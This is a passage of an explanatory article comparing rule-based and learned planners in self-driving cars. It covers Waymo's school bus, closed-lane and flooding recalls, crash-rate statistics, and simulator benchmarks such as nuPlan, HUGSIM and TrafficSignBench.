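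The two descriptions are compatible if the limits are written as explicit rules and a learned model decides when they apply. Some physical limits hardly need a learned model. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs about 19 m to stop, so a few lines of code can reject any plan that has it stopping in 10 m.

To apply a rule against passing a school bus, the software first has to recognise the bus and detect that its stop arm is out. Engineers could guarantee that the safety check rejects any plan to pass a bus whose stop arm it has detected, but they could only measure how often it detects one. The proof behind RSS also depends on perception.

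Alternatively, a trained model may judge whether a plan is legal, without a separate written rule for each law. The mention of reinforcement learning suggests that Waymo does this for at least some laws. Such a check would still be useful, since two models trained for different purposes may well make different mistakes. Waymo could measure the rate at which it catches violations, but couldn't guarantee that it catches them all. Neither post gives that rate or lists the laws the check covers.

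### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving

Waymo objects to using a single network to turn images into steering commands mainly because engineers can't easily tell how it reached a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, gave a second reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Even the best models hallucinate, he said, and a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they couldn't meet its safety bar "at the scale that we operate".

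Rare mistakes matter more as the number of rides grows. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so a dangerous mistake that happens once in a million rides would happen about every two weeks.

But neither post includes test results to support the claim, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants others to meet also favour a company with years of testing and driving data.

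Waymo's approach is closer to Tesla's than it first appears. Like Tesla, Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and it wants data rather than "brittle human priors" to determine what matters. Tesla emphasises that a network can learn human values from human driving, while Waymo emphasises that something else should check what the network learned. This is a good argument for having an output check, but it doesn't show how well Waymo's check works.

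### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta had stopped to let students off, with its red lights flashing and its left stop arm and front crossing arm extended. A Waymo car with no one at the wheel approached the right side of the bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near the students and drove off past the stop arm.

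NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo had also noticed a problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, dates the first known event to the same day, 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. This may be the Atlanta incident, although NHTSA described the car in Atlanta as stopping first.

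In October Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing school buses more often, and found a cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved a software change outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on its cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

Austin's school district had counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. One car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating when buses usually pick up and drop off students. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

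Waymo announced the recall in early December. In *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, Shepardson (2025) quotes the company as saying that the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance", a weaker claim than saying they had solved the problem. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software.

By early January the district knew of 20 incidents, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Two more followed on 12 and 14 January. That month the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own inquiry, as School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reported.

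### Staying stopped and getting out of the way

According to the recall report, the violations stemmed from software features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. These features are normally useful, since a car that blocks a bus can delay everyone on it. But while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as potentially blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car out of the way by driving past the flashing lights.

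So the requirement to stay stopped for the bus did conflict with the requirement to get out of its way, and the car followed the second, which was less important. The remedy confirms this reading, since Waymo says the new software no longer puts moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus.

The priorities were only part of the problem. The features for priority vehicles were in the software before August 2025, and Waymo says they hadn't caused this behaviour. It began with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then began to classify the car as impeding a priority vehicle when the car was waiting for a school bus. The report doesn't describe the wrong prediction, but the software may have predicted that a stationary bus would pull away.

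A bad prediction might not have mattered if the software had put staying stopped first. Even with the wrong priorities, the software would rarely have found a reason to move if its predictions had been better. In a rulebook like the one Censi and colleagues proposed, engineers could have read the order of the two requirements before the release and corrected it.

It isn't clear whether anyone could have read the order of priority in Waymo's software. The recall report refers to "features" and says the software "reasoned" that it should proceed, which could describe written code, a learned model or a mixture. If the features were code, one explicit rule overrode another. If they were learned, engineers may have discovered the order only by watching what the cars did. The report supports the claim that two requirements conflicted, but it doesn't establish that both were written rules.

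Even a correct ranking would need carefully worded rules. If an ambulance comes up behind a Waymo car that is waiting for a school bus, the car should probably move aside, but only if it can do so without passing the bus. The car can do this if the rule forbids only passing the bus, rather than all movement.

The output check should have caught these violations if it covered school bus law at the time, but the recall report doesn't mention the check. The check may not have included that law in 2025, it may have relied on the same prediction as the driving model, or it may have treated clearing the way for a priority vehicle as a valid exception. Each of these problems would need a different repair. Without knowing which occurred, it is hard to judge whether the separate check is a good design that Waymo hadn't finished or one that shares too much with the driving model.

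According to the report, the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is relevant to how dangerous the violations were, but the law doesn't let drivers pass a stopped school bus even if they are watching carefully. Stopping protects a child who steps out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them.

### A wrong answer from remote staff

The January incident in Austin had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

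The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars but don't drive them. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody crashed.

In this case, the car had stopped correctly, and a human agent told it that the rule didn't apply. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer or why the software asked. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or been careless. The software may have been uncertain about the lights, or Waymo may require its cars to ask before they proceed.

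NHTSA had already raised the possible role of remote staff in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, when it asked what criteria the software or the remote staff use to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. The recall report doesn't mention remote staff, so there is no good reason to blame them for the autumn incidents, and the November update may not have changed their role.

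One possible safeguard is a rule that the car can't pass a bus while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, even if a remote agent says it can. This would have prevented the January violation if the cameras had detected the arm. However, a false detection, or a bus with a broken stop arm, could leave a car stuck until someone came to move it. This would occasionally block traffic, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff near schoolchildren.

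The school district asked for something even simpler, a ban on driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Such a ban needs only a clock and a map, and doesn't require a learned model or a remote agent to recognise anything. The January incident happened during the morning school run, so Waymo was operating in Austin at such times two months after the update.

The three questions about rules have different answers for these violations. Waymo had a rule to stop for school buses throughout this period. In the autumn cases that the recall report explains, the cars recognised the bus but another requirement overrode the rule. In January, the failure was in recognising that the rule applied, and the person who was supposed to help got it wrong.

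### After the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether a recall had solved the problem. The blog Bot Mutiny examined the agency's filing in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. It will now assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the fix failed.

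The update may have worked even though "a majority" of the violations came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query. If there were ten violations a week in those nine weeks, there would have been 90 in all. If the update cut that to three a week, there would have been 105 over the next 35 weeks of school, which is more than half the total even though the weekly rate fell by 70%.

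These numbers are invented, and NHTSA's count may not run up to November. The public can't tell whether the fix helped without knowing how many incidents there were and how many school buses the cars met in each period.

The update could also have done exactly what Waymo said and still left other ways for the cars to break the law. For example, correct priorities wouldn't help a car that received a wrong answer from a remote worker in Michigan.

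Waymo has replied that it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is some evidence of improvement, particularly if many buses have stop-arm cameras, as the one in the January incident did. But schools are closed for much of the summer, and not every violation leads to a citation. For example, the 22 September event that Waymo lists as the first did not lead to one.

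### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also driven into roadworks on freeways, and these violations also recurred after a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where people were working.

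Waymo attributes the Phoenix events to a failure of perception. For the Bay Area, it says that the software put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The priority explanation resembles the school bus fault, because in each case one requirement took precedence over another that should have come first.

Ranking is harder at a coned-off lane than at a school bus. If a lorry swerves at the car, driving through the cones into the empty closed lane may be the safest option. RSS would allow this because it permits a car to break a traffic law to avoid a collision. But if the hazard is only a slow vehicle ahead, the car should brake and stay out of the closed lane. The software therefore has to assess how serious the hazard is and detect any workers behind the cones.

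Waymo's remedy, which reached all its driverless cars by 29 June, improved the recognition of construction zones and raised their priority. It also made cars slow down if they detected that they might be in one. Such a rule is useful for a learned system because it takes effect before the software has identified the zone with confidence.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one of them, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

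The day after the Route 101 incident, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the DMV's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the order changed the conditions of Waymo's permit, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere else, its second such pause of the year. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars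 detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars. It has no final fix yet, and for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

That remedy is an explicit rule, and probably the most dependable one in the episode. A map records which roads are freeways, so the car can follow the rule without recognising cones, signs or workers. But the rule also prevents all the freeway driving that the cars did well.

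### Flood water and police hand signals

Waymo used a similar restriction in April, after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. The fault was in how the software responded to the water, not in how it detected it. On faster roads, the software might only slow the car when it should have stopped.

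Here the rule itself seems to have been missing or too weak. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood, while it worked on a permanent fix. It could do that in hours because the restriction didn't require retraining a model.

Police officers directing traffic are a harder problem, because they improvise instructions that can contradict the signs and signals. In its August post, Waymo gives hand signals as an example of where its vision-language model helps. The model is too slow to control the car directly, so it provides "hints" about what an officer means.

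The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may therefore have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November.

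Most people would assume that an officer's "stop" applies until the officer says otherwise. That rule is easy to write down, and Autoware's junction code contains something like it, which makes a stopped car wait for an unbroken run of good readings before it moves. But the officer might walk away or get into a patrol car without signalling, and a car that kept waiting would block the junction.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan raises further cases, such as someone other than a police officer waving the car through a red light. He argues that driving involves social behaviour as well as following rules. He had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he saw police cars swerving with their lights on and stayed behind them.

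His example supports learned driving more than written rules, because nobody had given him a rule for traffic breaks. Yet a simple rule against overtaking police vehicles moving across the lanes with their lights on would have covered it, provided the perception system could recognise the manoeuvre. But someone would have to think of that rule in advance, along with rules for many other improvised situations.

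### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have a good safety record despite these problems. The company says they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Nusca also reports Waymo's figures of 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they depend on its estimate of how human drivers would have performed on the same roads. They are still much more informative than Tesla's figures for supervised driving, because no one was in the Waymo cars ready to brake. Differences this large, over this distance, are hard to explain by chance or by a choice of human drivers that somewhat favours Waymo.

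Waymo didn't offer freeway rides to the public in California until November 2025, so the total probably reflects driving on city streets more than on freeways. The average also doesn't show what happened in any one crash. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### How many miles would prove that the cars are safe

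Deaths are so rare that even 270 million miles of driving can't show much about them. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for events that haven't happened yet. If a car drives n miles without a fatal crash, they can be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate is below 3/n per mile.

To see where the 3 comes from, let λ be the true rate of fatal crashes per mile. If the crashes are independent and the rate stays constant, the probability of none in n miles is:

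P(no fatal crashes) = e^(−λn)

A rate is hard to believe if it would make the observed result of no fatal crashes very unlikely. Setting the probability of that result to 5% gives λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3.0, so λ ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one fatal crash would have been more than 95%.

| Fatal crash rate to rule out | Miles needed without a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| 1 per 30 million miles | 90 million |
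| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million |
| 1 per 500 million miles | 1.5 billion |
| 1 per 30 billion miles | 90 billion |

The top row is Mobileye's rough estimate for human drivers, converted to miles, and the bottom row is its target for a self-driving car. The actual American rate is closer to one per 100 million miles.

Even if Waymo's cars had had no fatal crashes in their 270 million miles, the upper limit on their fatal crash rate would be one per 90 million miles. That falls just short of showing that they have a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo's published percentages group deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give the number of fatal crashes. A single fatal crash would raise the distance needed to show a rate below one per 100 million miles from 300 million miles to about 474 million.

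Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and drove roughly 170 million more in the following year. At that pace, it would take nearly nine years to show that their rate of fatal crashes is a fifth of the human rate. The fleet is growing, which will shorten that time. The large reduction in serious injuries makes it likely, though not certain, that deaths have fallen too.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a constant rate, while Waymo keeps changing the software. A release in August 2025 introduced the school bus fault, after the cars had driven 100 million miles. Driving with earlier versions could not have revealed the fault because they didn't have it. The miles still provide some evidence about Waymo's methods and the parts of the software that stay the same, but each release needs some testing of its own.

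### Why a low crash rate doesn't show that the cars obey a rule

None of the known school bus violations caused a collision, so they don't appear in Waymo's crash figures. The same is true of the 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes.

Suppose that each week a fleet drives two million miles, meets 1,000 stopped school buses and illegally passes 50 of them. If one violation in 50,000 injures a child, there will be one injury every 1,000 weeks, or every two billion miles. Nobody would notice that in the fleet's overall injury rate, even if its cars illegally passed buses far more often than human drivers do.

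Waymo's cars might illegally pass school buses less often than human drivers do. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that January morning, and the company's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. Such a comparison could show that the cars reduce the danger to children overall, but not that they obey the law, which prohibits every such pass.

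Testing a specific rule takes far less driving than measuring a death rate. By the rule of three, 3,000 typical encounters with stopped buses without a violation would give 95% confidence that a car breaks the rule less than once in 1,000 encounters. The fleet in the example would meet that many buses in three weeks, so a company could repeat the test for every major release. A serious fault would show up sooner, since cars that still passed one bus in 20 would probably commit a violation within the first 60 encounters.

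This test requires counting the encounters as well as the violations. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether 12 citations came from a few hundred encounters or a hundred thousand.

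## Tests that pit rule-based planners against learned ones

Researchers can use a simulator to test whether rules or training make the better planner, changing only the planner and keeping sensors, maps and supervision the same. Crash records can't answer this question because Tesla's and Waymo's cars also differ in those other respects. The best-known simulator comparison grew out of a 2023 competition, and its result surprised the winning team.

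### The 2023 nuPlan challenge

The competition used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds and starts from a recorded scene. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car using a simple formula, while pedestrians and cyclists never react. In an open-loop test, nuPlan replays the whole recording, and the planner only predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds.

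Twenty-five teams entered, and the organisers ranked them by the average of one open-loop score and two closed-loop scores, each out of 100. The winners scored 90, and the next two teams scored 87 and 85. The winners describe their planner in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023). All the leading entries combined a learned forecast with hand-written rules, so the ranking alone shows little about how much each part contributed. Dauner and colleagues therefore tested the parts separately.

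### How PDM-Closed works

The rule-based part of the winning entry is called PDM-Closed. It chooses a trajectory in five steps:

1. It searches the map for a chain of lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
2. It forecasts the movements of other road users by assuming that they keep their current speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 trajectories, using five target speeds from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. At each speed, the car can follow the centre line or keep a metre to either side of it.
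4. It simulates how the car would actually move along each trajectory for four seconds.
5. It scores the results for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and picks the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

The speed along each trajectory comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old:

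acceleration = a × [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s\* a safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration fades near the target speed. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s, a is 1 m/s², δ is 4 and the safety margin is 20 m. If the vehicle ahead is 40 m away, the car accelerates at 0.55 m/s². At 20 m it brakes gently, at 0.2 m/s², and at 10 m it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

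Dauner and colleagues compared PDM-Closed with learned planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, a set they named Val14. PDM-Open, in the table, is a small network they trained to predict the human driver's path from the centre line and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users.

| Planner | Closed loop, traffic reacts | Closed loop, traffic replayed | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
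| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM alone (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |

Even the simple car-following formula drove better than every learned planner in the table. Many researchers working on learned planners had assumed that rule-based planners generalise badly, and had often left them out of comparisons.

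### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The order is nearly reversed in the open-loop column. PDM-Open came first there without any information about other cars, which makes it doubtful that an open-loop score measures driving ability.

One reason is that an open-loop test counts any departure from the human's path as an error, even a sensible one. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road, but its open-loop score was low. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it had to drive, its small errors built up and the car left the road.

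The winning entry used PDM-Closed for the first two seconds of each trajectory and a learned correction for the rest. NuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds to steer the car, so the correction didn't change the driving, but it raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84. When the researchers applied the correction to the whole trajectory, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

A company that judges its planner by how closely it predicts recorded driving could therefore make the planner worse while its scores improve.

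### Small errors that compound

PDM-Open drifted off the road because, as Pomerleau had foreseen in the 1980s, a model that copies good driving sees few examples of recovering from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a drive, where each step has a cost of at most 1. π is the learned model, π\* is the expert it copies, and T is the number of steps. ε is the probability that the model makes a mistake in a situation the expert would have been in.

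The square comes from the worst case. At each of the T steps, the model has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. If that mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, the model may get all the remaining steps wrong, making up to T mistakes. The total is at most T × ε × T, or εT².

Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and makes one mistake in every 10,000. In a 15-second scenario T is 150, so the model would make 0.015 mistakes on average if errors didn't compound. The bound is 2.25. Over a minute the figures are 0.06 and 36, so driving four times as long raises the bound sixteenfold. Real cars usually do much better than the bound because a driver who is 10 cm off line can steer back, but in some problems mistakes do grow quadratically.

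Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the model trains again on the enlarged data set. The extra error then grows roughly in proportion to the number of time steps, T, provided an expert could recover quickly from the model's mistakes. They tested this in a racing game, but using it on a road would mean letting the model make mistakes there before it could learn from them.

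Later work disagrees about how serious the problem is. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth if training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their result assumes that the expert is consistent and that the model can represent what the expert does.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such results apply better to chess moves or words than to steering, because a model can match a chess move exactly but never a steering angle. They prove that, for some systems, a simple imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system tends to damp out disturbances. More varied demonstrations can prevent this. In their experiments, committing to several actions at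 a time also helped, as did diffusion models, which generate actions by refining random noise.

Drift is a weakness of simple imitation, but learned planners can avoid much of it through reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the consequences of its own actions. *CaRL* (2025) reports a planner trained this way that scored 91.3 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reacting traffic. PDM-Closed scored just over 92 on both.

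### Learning the wrong cue

Imitation can also fail because the model learns an easier way to predict the human driver's actions than by responding to the road. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light. If the recording has 300 decisions to brake followed by 100 to accelerate, a model that always repeats the previous action gets 399 of the 400 right, or 99.75%, but a car it drives will never move off after stopping at a red light.

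The researchers found this copying in simulated walking and running robots. Models given two successive moments, from which they could work out the last action, repeated their actions more than the experts did, and the models that repeated most performed worst. Yet they predicted the experts' recorded actions better than models given only one moment. To correct this, the researchers trained the model against a second network, which penalised it for keeping information about the previous action that wasn't needed for the next one.

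Learned planners can similarly rely too much on data about the car's own motion. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a drop of nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop performance when a planner received more of this data. PlanCNN drove best among the learned planners in the nuPlan comparison, and Dauner and colleagues suggest this may be because it didn't receive that data.

A planner can also score well on a test by using shortcuts. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a model's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The model still had the road layout and its own speed, but no information about the traffic around it. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, it scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original model with cameras and 89.1 for PDM-Closed, which received the true positions of everything nearby.

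The first version of NAVSIM does not show that a blind car drives better than a rule-based one. The test scores a single four-second plan, and if the car is already braking for a red light, that strongly suggests to the model what the plan should be. Removing the cameras lowered performance much more in Bench2Drive, a fully closed-loop test with longer routes.

### Harder scenes and a planner that reasons in words

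PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so if a van blocks more of the road than a one-metre shift can avoid, the car waits behind it. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced InterPlan, a set of modified nuPlan scenes with parked cars, jaywalkers and other complications. PDM-Closed scored only 42%, though that was still the best of the planners tested. It passed a parked car in one of ten scenarios, the one with no oncoming traffic. With jaywalkers it did worse than plain IDM, partly because it looked only two seconds ahead when choosing its speed.

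Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, tested whether rules in general were to blame for such failures by extending PDM-Closed with more hand-written components. Their planner, RAD, searches for a new route through the lanes at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and favours trajectories that end nearer the destination. When the road is blocked, it reduces the penalties for leaving the proper lane or driving the wrong way, much as Junior's programmers did in 2007.

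They also built LAD, which uses a small language model. LAD receives a list of lanes and road users and chooses from a fixed set of trajectories. Before choosing, it can write a short phrase about the scene and its intended manoeuvre. Planning takes 43 milliseconds without text and 102 with up to ten tokens, both fast enough for closed-loop driving. A third planner, RAD-LAD, adds LAD's trajectory to the rule-based candidates and uses the rules to choose among them.

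| Planner | Val14 (ordinary scenes) | Test14-Hard | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| RAD (rules) | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| LAD (language model) | 78.4 | 70.8 | 40 |
| RAD-LAD (both) | 92.4 | 81.4 | 74 |

RAD's 30-point gain on InterPlan suggests that many scenes researchers had called hard were hard only for a planner that couldn't change lanes. This problem is worse in Test14-Hard, because its creators picked scenes that PDM-Closed handled badly.

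The evidence that reasoning in words helps is weaker. LAD beat earlier learned planners on both hard sets, but most of its improvement over the model it was built on came from adding stationary objects, such as barriers and cones, to its input. This added nearly nine points on Test14-Hard, while the language model and its text training added about two. Combining LAD with RAD gained one or two points over RAD alone. Ghosh and colleagues argue that language matters most where right of way is ambiguous. This is plausible, but these benchmarks contain too few such situations to test it well.

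RAD isn't purely hand-written either. Its candidates include typical trajectories drawn from recorded human driving, and the rules only choose among them.

Other comparisons also favour planners that combine rules with learning. *Mosaic* (2026) finds that learned planners on nuPlan improve substantially when they gain a rule-based component. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested planners on roadworks reconstructed from dashcam videos. The rule-based PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points with replayed traffic, and a hybrid came first. But the learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan driving, and every planner was given the layout of the roadworks. The test therefore did not cover the earlier stage at which Waymo's cars had trouble, when they failed to recognise closed ramps.

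### Old planners on a learned model's perception

Nearly all these results come from planners that are given the exact position of every object. A rule-based planner might do much worse when real perception introduces errors, while an end-to-end model could learn to allow for them. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, November 2026) is the most direct test of this.

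Look replaced only the learned planner in UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model. Each of the sixteen replacements combined one of four textbook methods for finding a path with one of four for choosing a trajectory along it. They used UniAD's vehicle detections, forecasts and road areas, with no detailed map.

The main test ran in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic camera images from reconstructed real drives and inserts extra cars. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the best scored 41.8. That planner searches for a path the car can physically follow around stationary obstacles, then optimises steering and speed over three seconds while checking where each moving car is likely to be.

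Picking the best of sixteen combinations after the test inflates the winner's score, but the gain was about seven times its standard error, and another combination did almost as well. Look had also tuned the planners on data other than HUGSIM.

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
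| Going the same way | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steering at the car | 13.9 | 12.9 |

In one run, UniAD's perception detected a stationary car 20 m ahead, but its learned planner drove into it. The textbook planner received the same detection and drove around the car. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route, so the learned planner was clearly at fault. In another 131, both planners hit something, so the cause could be either perception or planning.

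The textbook planner's caution explains only part of its gain. It started more slowly, but it gained most where the two planners drove at similar speeds.

Learned planning did better in several cases. When another car steered at the self-driving car, UniAD's forecasts failed to predict the turn, but its faster planner sometimes got past before the other car arrived. The textbook planner left the route more often in turns, because the road areas UniAD identified often left out the branch the planner needed. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of all sixteen.

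*Look* also tested the planners on nuScenes and nuPlan. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, a simple textbook planner was 0.735 m from the human driver's position on average, compared with 0.947 m for UniAD's planner. On nuPlan's Val14 test with replayed traffic, the textbook planner scored 90.0, close to PDM-Closed's 92.8. On Test14-Hard it scored 79.3, ahead of PDM-Closed's 75.2 but behind a learned planner with rule-based refinement, which scored 82.0.

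The planner that won on HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on Val14. The paths it found by search cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises but HUGSIM does not, so some of its HUGSIM gain may have come from driving that would be illegal on a real road. The result also concerns only one end-to-end model, which was not especially strong by 2026 standards.

### Do any of these planners obey traffic signs?

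A high driving score is weak evidence that a planner obeys traffic law. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides executable rules for 34 signs, each with an automatic check for violations, and places the signs on road layouts from Moscow. Its 29 types of scenario cover priority, speed, obstacles and routing, and the sign in each affects how the car should drive. For example, the shortest route to the destination may lead down a road with a no-entry sign.

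The researchers tested 17 planners on 5,800 scenes and counted a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. They ran eight planners first without sign rules, then with written constraints such as braking hard before a stop line. The table leaves out four variants of IDM with similar results.

| Planner | Success without sign rules | Success with sign rules |
|---|---|---|
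| IDM (rules) | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 5.9% | 67.3% |

The results in the first column look worse than they are, because nobody had told these planners what the signs meant. But they show that a "rule-based" planner doesn't necessarily follow traffic rules. IDM consists entirely of written rules, and it failed almost as often as the learned planners because none of its rules concern signs. Adding the right rules raised each planner's score by about 60 to 80 points, far more than the differences between planners.

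The seventeenth planner was PlanT-2 after further training on successful drives by the planners with sign rules. It succeeded in 72.3% of scenarios. When the researchers hid the identity of the signs in a sample of scenes, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it had learned to respond to the signs. It still broke the target rule in 3.4% of all episodes, and it complied only about 81% of the time at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts.

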